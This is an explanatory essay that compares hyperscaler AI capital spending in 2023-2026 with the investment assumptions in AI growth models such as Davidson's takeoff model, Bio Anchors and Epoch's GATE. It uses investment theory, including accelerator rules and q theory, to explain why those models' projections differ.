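# AI capital spending from 2023 to 2026 compared with the predictions of growth models

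## What is being compared, and the two theories of investment

AI capital spending is the money companies spend on the chips, servers, buildings and power equipment used for AI. Growth models of AI are sets of equations that describe how better AI raises economic output and how higher output pays for better AI. Every such model contains an assumption about how much the world will spend on computing power. Enough time has passed to check some of those assumptions against company accounts.

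The two theories make very different assumptions about investment. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, guessed that worldwide spending on AI computing would double about every three years. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, used a model that calculates the best spending path for the world as a whole, which came to $25 trillion for 2025 alone. Actual spending fell in between. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. At that pace spending doubles in a little over a year, much faster than Davidson guessed. Yet the four companies' own forecasts for the whole of 2026 add up to about $730 billion, roughly 3 percent of the model's optimal figure for the year before. These figures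 do not all measure quite the same thing, but the gaps are wide enough to remain even if the definitions differ considerably.

The two projections use different theories of how investors behave. Davidson set the growth rate of spending by hand, as if spending followed a rule, while Potlogea and Ho's model calculates spending from the returns it will bring. Economists have argued over these two theories for most of a century, mostly about investment in factories and machine tools.

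### What the money buys

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets in a given period. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) gives a projection of more than $700 billion in capex for these five in 2026, about three quarters of it for AI infrastructure.

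The share of this capital spending that goes to AI is uncertain. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), nearly all of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft quoted for 2025 was for AI and data centers, as was "the vast majority" of Amazon's $100 billion or more. Alphabet put most of its $75 billion into servers and data centers. But a data center can also host email and ordinary file storage, and company reports seldom separate spending on these uses from spending on AI.

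AI labs (companies that develop frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) mostly rent their computing power. The hyperscaler records the rent as revenue and its spending on the machines as capex, so adding a lab's computing bill to the hyperscalers' capex counts the same machines twice.

All of them want compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so modellers multiply compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might do as much as ten with 2020 software.

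### Why a growth model needs an investment assumption

Davidson's framework makes the dependence on money easy to see. For the largest training run in the world,

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP.

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. An error of 20 percentage points a year in spending growth therefore causes an equal error in the growth of effective compute.

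*GATE* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI's paper on the model behind the $25 trillion figure, describes a loop. Investment buys hardware, which adds to a stock that slowly wears out. The stock of hardware and the quality of the software together determine what share of the economy's tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. More automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in hardware and research. Engineers can estimate most of these links from data on chips and algorithms, but they can't estimate the share of output reinvested this way, because it depends on people's financial choices. The modeller has to assume either a fixed rule or the choices a sensible investor would make.

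### Investment by rule of thumb

Rule-of-thumb investment follows a simple formula in current or past quantities. The plainest one comes from the Solow model, the textbook growth model of the 1950s:

I = sY.

Here I is investment, Y is output and s is a fixed share. With an output of 100 and a share of 0.2, the economy invests 20, whether a new machine will pay for itself in one year or in thirty. For a single company, operating cash flow (the cash it earns by running the business) can replace output. *The Performance of Traditional Macroeconomic Models of Businesses' Investment Spending*, a 2001 article by Kopcke and Brauman from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reported that since the 1940s the internal cash flow of American businesses had consistently come to more than 85 percent of their capital budgets.

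A second formula, the accelerator, ties investment to the growth of sales. Suppose a company wants v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly sales, and a fraction δ of its capital K wears out each year. Then

Iₜ = v(Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁) + δK,

where Y now stands for sales and t for the year. Investment depends on the change in sales, so it drops back to bare replacement as soon as sales stop growing, even if they stop at a record high. Kopcke and Brauman's version spreads the response over many quarters, because projects have to pass through planning, approval, contracting and installation, and because managers want to see whether a rise in orders will last. They also point out an awkward property. When growth steps up and then stays at the higher rate, accelerator investors go on underestimating how much capital they will need.

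The third formula simply repeats a growth rate:

Iₜ = (1 + g)Iₜ₋₁.

Doubling every three years means a g of about 0.26. Davidson's projection is of this kind. He looked at chip-industry revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions output in wartime, and picked a rate that seemed about right for an industry facing sudden demand. His rule is a stand-in for behavior he chose not to model in detail, and he did not claim that anyone sets budgets by it. Kopcke and Brauman found a lot of inertia in the American data, with years of high investment tending to follow one another. Habit would produce that pattern, but so would any cause of investment that lasts for several years.

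### Investment that looks ahead

Forward-looking investment weighs today's cost against expected future returns. For a whole economy the standard treatment goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928. It uses a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who divides output between consumption and investment so as to make people as well off as possible over the long run. Along the best path,

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/η.

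Here, r is the return on one more unit of capital after wear and tear, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience. η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and so how much they dislike uneven consumption. With r at 5 percent, ρ at 1 percent and η at 2, consumption should grow by 2 percent a year. If r suddenly rose to 21 percent, consumption should grow by 10 percent a year. Growth that fast needs a rapidly growing stock of capital, so the planner has to invest output that people could otherwise have consumed.

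GATE's planner solves a problem of this type but has more options, since it can invest in computing hardware, hardware research, software research or ordinary capital. In the basic version, it also knows in advance how automation will unfold. The potential return is very large because, under full automation, AI would capture much of the world's labor income, which Potlogea and Ho put at around $50 trillion a year.

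The Ramsey rule is less useful for predicting how investment responds to a single piece of good news. Higher expected returns are a reason to invest more, but people also expect to be richer over their lifetimes, which is a reason to save less now. In a plain Ramsey model, the second effect can be larger. A company does not face this conflict because it has no consumption to smooth. It can use the going interest rate to compare a machine's value with its cost.

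In the q theory of investment, q is the value to a company of one more installed unit of capital, divided by the price of buying that unit. The value is the sum of the profits the unit will bring in, each discounted to the present at the interest rate. If q is above 1, the unit is worth more than it costs.

One might expect the company to buy without limit at that point. Adjustment costs stop it: expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly, because suppliers charge for speed and crews get in each other's way. If those costs rise with the square of the expansion, one more unit costs its price plus an extra amount proportional to the pace. The company expands until that full cost equals q. Reed College's *Investment Models*, a set of lecture notes, gives the result as

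I = (q − 1)/a,

where I is investment beyond replacement and a measures how steeply the cost of hurrying rises. Johns Hopkins University's *The Abel (1981)-Hayashi (1982) Marginal q Model* has the same rule in proportional form, with q determining the percentage growth of the capital stock. GATE charges its planner a squared adjustment cost too, so the $25 trillion is what remains after the model has made haste expensive.

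### One piece of news, four investors

A hypothetical company has $100 billion of computing capacity. A tenth of it wears out each year, so replacement costs $10 billion. The capacity brings in $20 billion a year, which leaves $10 billion after replacement. Each dollar of capacity therefore yields ten cents a year forever, and at an interest rate of 10 percent, that income is worth exactly one dollar. Since q is 1, there is no reason to expand, and all four kinds of investor spend $10 billion a year on replacement.

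Then credible news arrives that in three years capacity will earn twice as much after replacement costs. If *a* is 0.025 per billion dollars of yearly expansion, spending in billions of dollars is as follows.

| Investor | This year | Next year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of cash flow | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Accelerator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Repeated growth rate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
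| Forward-looking (q theory) | 40 | 46 | 53 | 60 |

The forward-looking company starts investing at once because, from year three, each dollar of capacity will earn an extra ten cents a year. That stream will be worth a dollar when it starts and is worth 75 cents today, so q jumps to 1.75. Dividing 0.75 by 0.025 gives $30 billion of expansion, on top of $10 billion of replacement. A year later, q has risen to 1.83 because the payoff is closer, and there is more equipment to replace. The price of computing has still not changed. In the first year the company takes in $20 billion and spends $40 billion, before the extra cost of expanding quickly, so it has to raise the rest from lenders or shareholders.

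The company that invests half its cash flow doesn't change its spending until its cash flow rises from $20 billion to $30 billion in year three. The accelerator company, which holds $5 of capacity per dollar of sales, also waits until its sales rise by $10 billion, then orders $50 billion of new capacity on top of replacement. The company that repeats last year's growth rate in spending had flat spending before the news, so its spending stays flat afterward.

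In year three, the accelerator company and the forward-looking company both spend $60 billion. One already owns twice as much capacity as the other, but a reader couldn't tell which company is which from that year's accounts alone.

The example assumes a company too small to affect prices. If its rivals hear the same news and also build, the new capacity reduces what each unit earns, and q jumps by less. The Johns Hopkins notes cover a similar case, in which a rise in productivity is announced in advance and returns fall as capital accumulates. Investment jumps at the announcement, keeps rising until the productivity increase takes effect, and then declines as the capital stock catches up.

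### Telling the investors apart

The years before the revenue arrives are therefore the most informative. If a company raises spending on news alone, before its sales or prices have changed, it is looking ahead. Tax reforms are a clean test because they change the return on capital on a known date. The Reed notes describe work by Cummins, Hassett and Hubbard on 13 major changes to American corporate tax between 1962 and 1988. Investment responded to q much more strongly in the reform years than in ordinary years, when researchers struggle to find any link. So companies seem to look ahead when the news is clear enough for outsiders to date it.

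A company that doesn't invest after good news may also be looking ahead. Money spent on a half-built data center is hard to recover. If returns are uncertain and the project can wait, waiting to learn more is itself valuable, so a careful investor may rationally delay.

Another sign is how closely spending depends on current cash. Under the fixed-share rule, spending moves with this year's cash flow and stays within it, whereas the forward-looking company in the example borrowed. But a forward-looking company's spending can also follow its cash flow. Outside money can cost more than a company's own, and when it does, a forward-looking company short of cash will invest less than it would like. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen found in 1988 that investment depended less on cash flow among companies that paid dividends, which tended to be larger and older. The hyperscalers resemble that group more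 than the AI labs do. Strong cash flow can also show that a company's past investments are paying off, which gives it some reason to make more of them. Spending that keeps rising when cash flow does not is much harder to explain with the fixed-share rule.

Forecast errors give a third kind of evidence. An investor who uses everything known today will still make mistakes about next year, but they should be unpredictable, too low about as often as too high. The accelerator investor makes errors in the same direction for as long as growth keeps accelerating, so an outsider could predict them. We can test this with company guidance, the forecast a company publishes of its own spending. Fitzgerald's tally of 2026 guidance for the four largest spenders rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October. Upward revisions every year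 would suggest predictable errors, but one year's revision proves very little. The October decrease came from Microsoft, which cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Either kind of investor could make that error about construction schedules.

The formulas can also be compared by how well they fit past investment. In 1994, Kopcke and Howrey estimated each formula on data up to 1984 for 396 American manufacturers, then forecast investment from 1985 to 1992. The typical error was under 7 percent of investment for the accelerator and cash-flow formulas, and about 17 percent for q. Oliner, Rudebusch and Sichel (1995), in *New and Old Models of Business Investment*, likewise found that traditional formulas forecast better than equations derived from forward-looking optimization. Kopcke and Brauman later found, however, that in the whole economy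 investment no longer tracked output growth alone or cash flow closely, and that formulas including the cost of capital did better.

Even if the rules clearly predicted investment better, that wouldn't show why firms invest. Past sales are often a decent forecast of future sales, so a forward-looking manager in a steady industry can invest just as the accelerator rule predicts. Researchers also usually measure q from stock prices, which reflect everything a company owns. Amazon's share price reflects the value of its shops as well as its next data center, but only the data center's value matters in deciding whether to build it.

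A company may also mix the two theories. Kopcke and Howrey note that analysts often combine elements of several formulas, and a hyperscaler could do something similar when it budgets. It might use this year's cash flow to cap total spending, then choose sites and power contracts based on a ten-year forecast of demand. Good news would then raise spending early, but only up to the cap.

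## Projections from fixed spending rules and extended trends

The doubling every three years is one setting in a larger simulation, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which Davidson published in 2023. At each time step, the FTM calculates the effective compute in the world's largest training run, calculates how many tasks AI can then do, and updates the economy to match. The FTM does not simulate decisions about how much to invest. Davidson thought the money might come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue, or from outsiders drawn in by impressive demonstrations, but he modelled neither in detail.

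### Spending as a share of a share

The long write-up behind the summary, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, breaks the money into three terms:

spending on the largest run = GWP × share of GWP spent on compute × share of that compute used in the run.

Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, grows by 3 percent a year without help from AI. The share of GWP spent on compute grows by 19 percent a year. Global compute spending is GWP multiplied by that share, so it grows by 22 percent a year. The rates add exactly because they are continuously compounded. Compounded annually, the 22 percent rate is equivalent to 25 percent, and spending doubles in a little over three years.

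In effect this is the Solow rule, I = sY, with an s that rises on a fixed schedule. Spending responds to the economy only through output, Y. If automation lifted GWP growth from 3 to 7 percent, compute spending would grow by 26 percent instead of 22. Davidson called this link conservative, since a world with high demand for chips would probably put a more than proportional share of its new wealth into making them. The link also takes a long time to matter. In a simple version of the model without bottlenecks, automation adds more to spending growth than the 22 percent rule only after AI performs about 45 percent of cognitive tasks.

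The FTM also separates yearly chip purchases from the stock of chips. Each year's stock is the previous year's stock plus new purchases, and training runs draw on the whole stock. If purchases start to grow faster, the stock responds with a delay, just as a company's computing capacity lags behind its capex.

### Where the 22 percent came from

Davidson expected that once governments and large companies understood what AI was worth, money would be plentiful but chips would be scarce. When he was writing, nobody could have spent $100 billion a year on AI chips, because Nvidia, which made a large part of them, had data-center revenue of about $10 billion a year. He therefore based the 22 percent on how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried very hard, rather than on willingness to pay, and looked for precedents.

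| Precedent | Growth a year | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in wartime | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He gave the first row the least weight because weak demand had held back the chip industry but would not hold back a world racing to build AI. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5, 25 and 17.5 percent, which average just under 22 percent. He said he would be surprised if the true figure were below 10 percent or above 40 percent.

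None of the three is a close match. TSMC's revenue can grow because it takes customers and engineers from rivals, which the world as a whole cannot do. Its capital spending was growing by 35 percent a year, so higher prices were not the only reason its revenue rose. But its workforce was growing by only 8 percent, and Davidson doubted that output could keep growing by 30 percent for long with so few new people. The munitions figures come from countries that refitted existing factories during the Second World War, but chipmakers cannot refit a car plant to make advanced chips. The factory row is based on building times of two to five years and on the assumption that the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, as if each existing plant trained the staff for one more. Davidson thought this assumption was aggressive.

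He also considered the closest precedent, the market for AI chips, but set it aside. That market was already growing by about 30 percent a year, faster than the rate his rule gave for a world in full pursuit of AI. He reasoned that AI chips were probably displacing other chips on existing production lines, which can't continue once AI chips fill most of the lines. That argument is sound for the long run, but displacement could still let AI spending outgrow the chip industry for the first several years. At the time, AI chips brought in about $20 billion of the industry's $550 billion in revenue.

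The method also measures dollars differently from company accounts. Davidson assumed that spending grows at the same rate as the number of chips produced, and that every improvement in a chip's performance shows up as more FLOP per dollar. He left out price rises caused by a shortage. If buyers paid twice as much for the same chips, the FTM would show no extra investment, while the buyers' accounts would show capex doubling. He recognized that this would make his dollar figures predictably too low, but he cared about the quantity of computing in the world. Any comparison of the 22 percent with company accounts has to allow for this difference, and for buildings and power equipment, which are included in capex but not in a chip count.

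### The share that goes to one training run

The last term in the formula can grow much faster, because a single project can use a larger share of the world's existing chips. Davidson used an estimate that all the world's separate graphics chips, running nonstop for a year, could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Including weaker processors, such as those in phones, raised the figure to about 2 × 10²⁹. He thought a single training run could realistically use a tenth of the total, for example 30 percent of the world's chips for four months. The largest publicly known run in mid-2022 had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so by these estimates training runs could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 without any new chips.

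He expected most of that room to be used up by 2030. Spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold, from roughly $10 million for Google's PaLM model to about $4 billion, while total spending on graphics chips would grow only about fivefold. That would leave room for a further 10- to 100-fold increase. In the FTM, the share then stays constant until investors recognize AI's potential, after which it rises again.

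It is unclear how fast the share rises, because Davidson's documents give different rates. His summary says the share roughly triples each year but gives the growth rate as 72 percent. With continuous compounding, 72 percent only doubles the share each year, and tripling it would take 110 percent. The full report also contains both a faster and a slower rate. In the passage that works out the estimate, Davidson settles on a tenfold increase every two years, which is 110 percent, after noting that the share had grown even faster between 2012 and 2018 and that further scaling would run into harder engineering problems. The chapter's opening summary and closing calculation use 75 percent.

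The lower figure is close to a tenfold increase every three years, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. He uses it in his main calculation, where spending on the largest run grows by 97 percent a year at first (75 plus 22) and by 22 percent a year once the share reaches its maximum.

The choice matters less than one might expect. The table starts at wake-up and assumes the share can rise tenfold. Every figure is a multiple of the starting value.

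| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute spending | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Largest run, share growing 75% | 1 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 18 |
| Largest run, share growing 110% | 1 | 3.7 | 14 | 19 |

At the faster rate, the share reaches its ceiling just after the second year, and the slower version almost catches up by the third. But if the share could rise a hundredfold, the largest run after three years would be 18 times its starting size at the slower rate and 52 times at the faster one.

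One scenario in the report is much more abrupt than either. A single large buyer makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and trains a model with a hundred times as much compute as any before it. This could happen without a rise in global spending on chips. The size of the largest training run and the industry's total capex therefore need not rise together, and the FTM bases AI's abilities on the size of the largest run.

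Both shares have ceilings. Davidson let compute spending rise to 10 percent of GWP, about $10 trillion a year. He reasoned from wages, which take up about 60 percent of GDP. If AI did the work, the world might pay a comparable amount to rent chips, but he cut the figure heavily to allow for other costs and for AI labor being cheaper than human labor. One run can use a tenth of the compute, so training spending stops near 1 percent of GWP, or about $1 trillion. (In a few places the report still has an older ceiling of 30 percent for compute, which would allow 3 percent for a single run.)

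The ceiling on compute spending, 10 percent of gross world product, hardly matters. Starting from the $20 billion AI chip market, with spending's share of gross world product growing by 19 percent a year, it would take about 32 years to reach the ceiling. The simulation usually reaches AI that can do all cognitive work long before then.

### When investors wake up

The wake-up in the FTM represents a change in how people value AI. Davidson thought that governments, chip manufacturers and investors already knew AI was strategically important but, judging by their actions, greatly underestimated it. He expected that powerful governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies would eventually realize that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. This would happen at the latest when AI was producing that much, and more likely much earlier, after some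 striking demonstrations. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the wake-up as a sudden shift from a period when only a few risk-seeking investors will pay for large training runs to one when everyone can see that AI is very important.

Davidson set the simulation's trigger at the point when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and would take an organization less than a year if it made this a priority.

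World GDP is about $100 trillion, and roughly half of it goes to labor, so automating 1 percent of tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year, and the trigger of 6 percent is worth about $3 trillion. When Davidson was writing, estimates of the whole AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. The $3 trillion is potential value that nobody needs to have earned or tried to earn, so a company's revenue can't show whether the world has passed the trigger.

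The date of the wake-up also depends on an assumption that has little to do with investors. The FTM needs to know how much effective compute it takes to automate 5 percent of tasks, 10 percent, and so on, and there is no data from which to measure this. The model's code fills in the whole curve from two numbers. One is the compute needed to automate everything, T. The other is the gap G, which is how many times more compute full automation takes than 20 percent automation. With u as the seventh root of G, the requirements are

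- 20 percent of tasks: T/u⁷
- 10 percent: T/u^8.5
- 5 percent: T/u^9.5

Interpolating between the last two puts the 6 percent trigger at T/u^9.3. Davidson's best guesses were 10³⁶ FLOP for T and 10,000 for G, so investors wake up when the largest training run reaches about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, adjusted for algorithmic progress since the start.

If the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder to automate than Davidson thought, and nothing else changes, T becomes 10³⁹ and G becomes 10 million. The requirement for 20 percent of tasks stays at 10³² FLOP, but u rises from 3.7 to 10, and the trigger falls to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a tenth of its former level. Investors then react almost two and a half years earlier because the last tasks to be automated are harder, which makes little sense as a theory of investment.

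A link between the two ends of the curve is plausible. If tasks above the 20 percent mark vary widely in difficulty, the ones below it may well vary widely too, and some of them would be easy. But this gives no reason to prefer the seventh root to any other formula. Someone could just as reasonably set the early requirements as constant fractions of the 20 percent requirement, and then a change of view about the hardest tasks wouldn't move the wake-up.

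### What changes at wake-up

The wake-up trigger hardly changes global compute spending, the series most comparable to capex. Davidson's forecasts for 2030 imply a fivefold rise in spending on graphics chips over the eight years from 2022, or growth of about 20 percent a year before wake-up, compared with 22 percent after it. Over three years, spending grows 1.8-fold at the earlier rate and 1.9-fold at the later one. An error of two and a half years in the trigger date would change global compute spending by only about 5 percent.

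The largest run is more sensitive. A 400-fold rise over eight years is 75 percent a year, of which the rising share accounts for 55 percentage points. At that rate, the run grows about 9-fold in three years, compared with 18- or 19-fold after wake-up. If the wake-up came after 2030, when the share has stopped rising, growth would increase even more sharply, from about 20 percent a year to 97 percent or more.

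Growth in research spending also rises, from about 4 percent a year to 17 percent for hardware and from about 20 percent to 25 percent for software. For the hardware figure, Davidson looked at American defense research spending in the 1950s, which grew by 15 percent a year, and at recent research spending at Nvidia (19 percent) and at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines (17 percent). Spending on the early American space program grew by 36 percent a year, but it started from almost nothing.

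This is in some tension with his account of the wake-up, in which he expected investment to grow as fast as possible until it reached trillions of dollars a year. At 22 percent growth, a $20 billion market takes almost 18 years to reach even $1 trillion. He would answer that building enough chip factories really does take that long, and that if production is the limit, impatient investors can only bid up prices, which the FTM does not model. Still, the growth rate of compute spending changes by only a couple of percentage points in this projection, even though investors have discovered an enormous opportunity.

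A rule that sets only the growth rate also can't produce a sudden jump in spending. In the earlier example of four investors, the forward-looking company quadrupled its spending in the year it heard the news. Under the FTM's rules, the awakened investors start from last year's level and increase spending a little faster. Davidson worried about this limitation for hardware research. He noted that a one-time jump in the budget would bring cheaper computing much sooner. Without one, faster growth in annual budgets takes over a decade to be fully reflected in the accumulated stock of research. He kept the smooth path anyway. In his summary, he wrote that research spending could plausibly more than double in one quick step, but that he wasn't sure the field could use so much money well.

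Davidson's slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, compare his projection with the recent past. Spending on the largest training runs had multiplied by about 3.2 each year over the preceding decade. He projected that it would double each year during the period in which AI goes from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating all of them. He noted that this could be wrong in either direction, since spending could speed up if important actors began to take AI seriously, or slow down as projects ran into limits on budgets and the world's chip supply. His central guess was that the limits would have the larger effect, so the FTM projected slower growth in spending than the existing trend in training costs.

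### Bio Anchors and the $200 billion plateau

The FTM grew out of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors (Bio Anchors), which had an even stronger slowdown built in. Bio Anchors estimated when AI developers would be able to afford a training run large enough for transformative AI. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and other biological systems to estimate how much compute such a run would need, then projected progress in algorithms, chip prices and spending forward until they met that requirement.

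In Davidson's account, her spending rule has two stages. The cost of the largest run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1 percent of American GDP, then grows by 3 percent a year. The first stage applies a constant growth rate, and the second is a simple fixed-share rule, because spending grows at roughly the pace of the economy.

The switch to the plateau comes at about $200 billion. Davidson projected that the largest training run in 2030 would cost $4 billion, in line with Cotra's projections. At her rate of growth, the cost would reach the plateau 14 years later, around 2044.

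The two forecasts diverge after the largest training run passes $200 billion. Five years later, the largest run costs about $230 billion under Cotra's rule and about $600 billion under Davidson's, which keeps doubling the cost about every three years. Davidson's forecast reaches the $1 trillion ceiling a little more than seven years after passing $200 billion.

Much of the disagreement is about the economy in which the spending would happen. A training run that costs 1 percent of American GDP looks extravagant in an economy like today's, but Davidson argued that by the time anyone could consider one, earlier AI systems would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year, and a trillion-dollar project would look much more ordinary. His higher spending ceiling was one of several changes that moved the median date for AI able to do all cognitive work from 2053 under Bio Anchors to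 2043. He also counted the effect of AI speeding up its own development, so the higher ceiling explains only part of the ten-year shift.

### Extending the recent trend

By 2024 AI investment was booming, and forecasters began to extrapolate from the boom and publish dollar projections for specific years. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave one of the steepest. It put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion for 2024 and projected about $500 billion for 2026, $2 trillion for 2028 and $8 trillion for 2030, so investment would nearly double every year for six years.

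Aschenbrenner extended the existing growth trend and then asked whether anything physical would stop it. He estimated that the 2030 figure would require about as much electricity as the United States was then generating, and several times TSMC's existing output of its most advanced chips. He considered this extraordinarily difficult but possible, and treated the obstacles as problems to be solved. Davidson had instead based his growth rate on a similar obstacle, the time and skill needed to expand chip production.

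He also projected that the largest single training cluster would cost more than $1 trillion by 2030. Davidson had projected that the largest training run that year would cost $4 billion. A cluster should cost perhaps ten times as much as a run, because its machines will do many jobs over several years while a run's cost covers only the months it uses them, but these two projections differ by a factor of 250.

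The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, started from chips instead of dollars. It projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year and the performance of each chip 1.35-fold. Together these multiply the world's stock of AI computing by about 2.25 a year, or roughly ten times between March 2025 and December 2027. Davidson's dollar figures are in effect a count of chips, so the 1.65 is directly comparable to his 1.25. Spending could grow faster than the chip count if better chips cost more.

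| Projection | What grows | Growth a year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTM, after wake-up | Global compute spending | 1.25× | 1.9× |
| Bio Anchors, before the plateau | Cost of the largest run | 1.3× | 2.3× |
| *AI 2027* | AI chips produced | 1.65× | 4.5× |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024–2030 | Total AI investment | 1.9× | 7.3× |

The later forecasts show faster growth because they were made after spending had taken off, and extending recent growth during a boom produces a steep path. This method cannot distinguish a lasting change from a temporary surge. Davidson's precedents had the opposite weakness. They came mostly from industries that had never seen demand on this scale, so he had to guess how much faster those industries could expand.

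Epoch AI, the institute behind GATE, argued in 2025 that simple extrapolation leaves out lead time, the delay between deciding to build a cluster and having it running. Larger clusters take longer because they need new power plants, new grid connections and eventually new chip factories. Extending the spending trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but allowing for longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

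The delay matters so much because Epoch expected investors to commit to larger clusters only after seeing what smaller ones earn. A company certain of the returns could order the trillion-dollar cluster today and wait for it, but an unsure company goes through the delay at each step. A hypothetical company with a $10 billion cluster in 2025 might plan to reach $1 trillion in two tenfold steps, starting the second only once the first is running. It would get there in 2030 if each step took two and a half years, or in 2035 if each took five. Investors who consider future returns and find it worthwhile to wait for evidence can therefore produce what looks like a bend in a trend line.

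## Projections from a model that chooses the best spending path

In Epoch's argument about lead times, investors build in steps because they don't know how much a larger cluster will earn. By contrast, the social planner in the default version of GATE knows from the start how much computing power it takes to automate every task in the world economy, and it chooses AI spending for all future years at once. For 2025, it chooses to spend about a quarter of world output.

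### From computing power to output

*GATE* divides investment between buying hardware and researching better hardware and software. Better software gets more out of every chip already installed, while better hardware only helps with chips bought later.

Each year the planner divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it. Training adds to a single continuous run, and the size of that run determines which tasks AI can do. AI can do 10 percent of tasks until the run reaches an effective size of about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The share then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase and reaches 100 percent at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. AI can partly make up for a small training run by computing for longer on each problem, which at the default settings has the same effect as making the run 300 times larger. Even with that help, the largest run has to reach about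 230 times its size at the start of 2025 before AI can do any new tasks.

The compute left for running AI becomes "digital workers". Their number on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by what one worker needs, which ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. On tasks that AI can do, digital workers and people are interchangeable. Output then follows from two equations:

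E = (∫ Eᵢ^(−0.65) di)^(−1/0.65)

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

Eᵢ is the labor on task i, E is the effective labor of the whole economy, K is ordinary capital and A is a constant. The value 0.65 appears twice by coincidence. The negative exponent makes the tasks complements, so a shortage of labor on one task limits what the others can contribute. If AI supplied unlimited labor for 30 percent of tasks and people moved to the other 70 percent, output would rise about 50 percent under these equations. It would then stay at that level until AI could do more tasks or the world built more ordinary capital.

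### What the planner maximizes

The planner's goal is the total well-being of a typical household over all future time:

welfare = ∫ e^(−(ρ − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth (0.25 percent a year by default). ρ and η have the same meanings as in the Ramsey rule and are set to 5 percent and 1.45. With η at 1.45, a person who consumes twice as much gets only 37 percent as much benefit from an extra dollar, so the planner cuts current consumption only if the return is high.

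Each year's output limits what it can spend:

consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ output

Two more equations carry the stocks from one year to the next:

change in ordinary capital = new capital − 6.5% of existing capital

change in compute = H × new hardware − 30% of existing compute

H is the computing power that a dollar of hardware provides. The 30 percent figure comes from failure rates in Titan, an American supercomputer whose graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average.

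GATE is too complicated to solve with algebra, so a program starts from a guess at every year's decisions and repeatedly adjusts them to raise welfare. It works in one-year steps and covers 160 years to get a reliable answer for the first 80. The first year's spending isn't tied to what the world spent the year before, whereas a real company that spent $50 billion one year would find it hard to spend $5 trillion the next. Epoch AI's documentation for the model gives this missing constraint as the reason that simulated investment can start far from actual investment.

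### The price of haste

Adjustment costs are the only thing that restrains a jump in hardware purchases, apart from the consumption given up to pay for them. For ordinary capital, the extra cost rises with the square of the expansion, as in the textbook version of q theory. For compute it is much steeper, because the supply chain for AI chips is so hard to expand. Let V be the normal price of the whole existing stock of compute, and g the amount of new hardware in a year as a multiple of that stock. With the default settings,

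total cost = V × ((1 + 2g)⁴ − 1)/8.

The starting stock can perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, so V is about $10 billion.

| New hardware, relative to existing stock | Cost at normal price | Total cost in GATE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3× (replacement only) | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 1× | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 2× | $20 billion | $780 billion |
| 5× | $50 billion | $18 trillion |

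If most of the planner's $25 trillion goes on hardware, nearly all of it is the extra cost of adding that hardware quickly. The paper estimates that actual spending on compute in 2024 was $200 billion, and by this formula a hundred times as much money buys only about four times as much new hardware. The starting stock of $10 billion looks too small for a world that spends $200 billion a year on compute. The paper cites estimates of the world's computing power that are about ten times higher, but reduces them because AI could not use all of it. With the higher figure, the hundredfold increase in spending would buy about five times as much new hardware instead of four.

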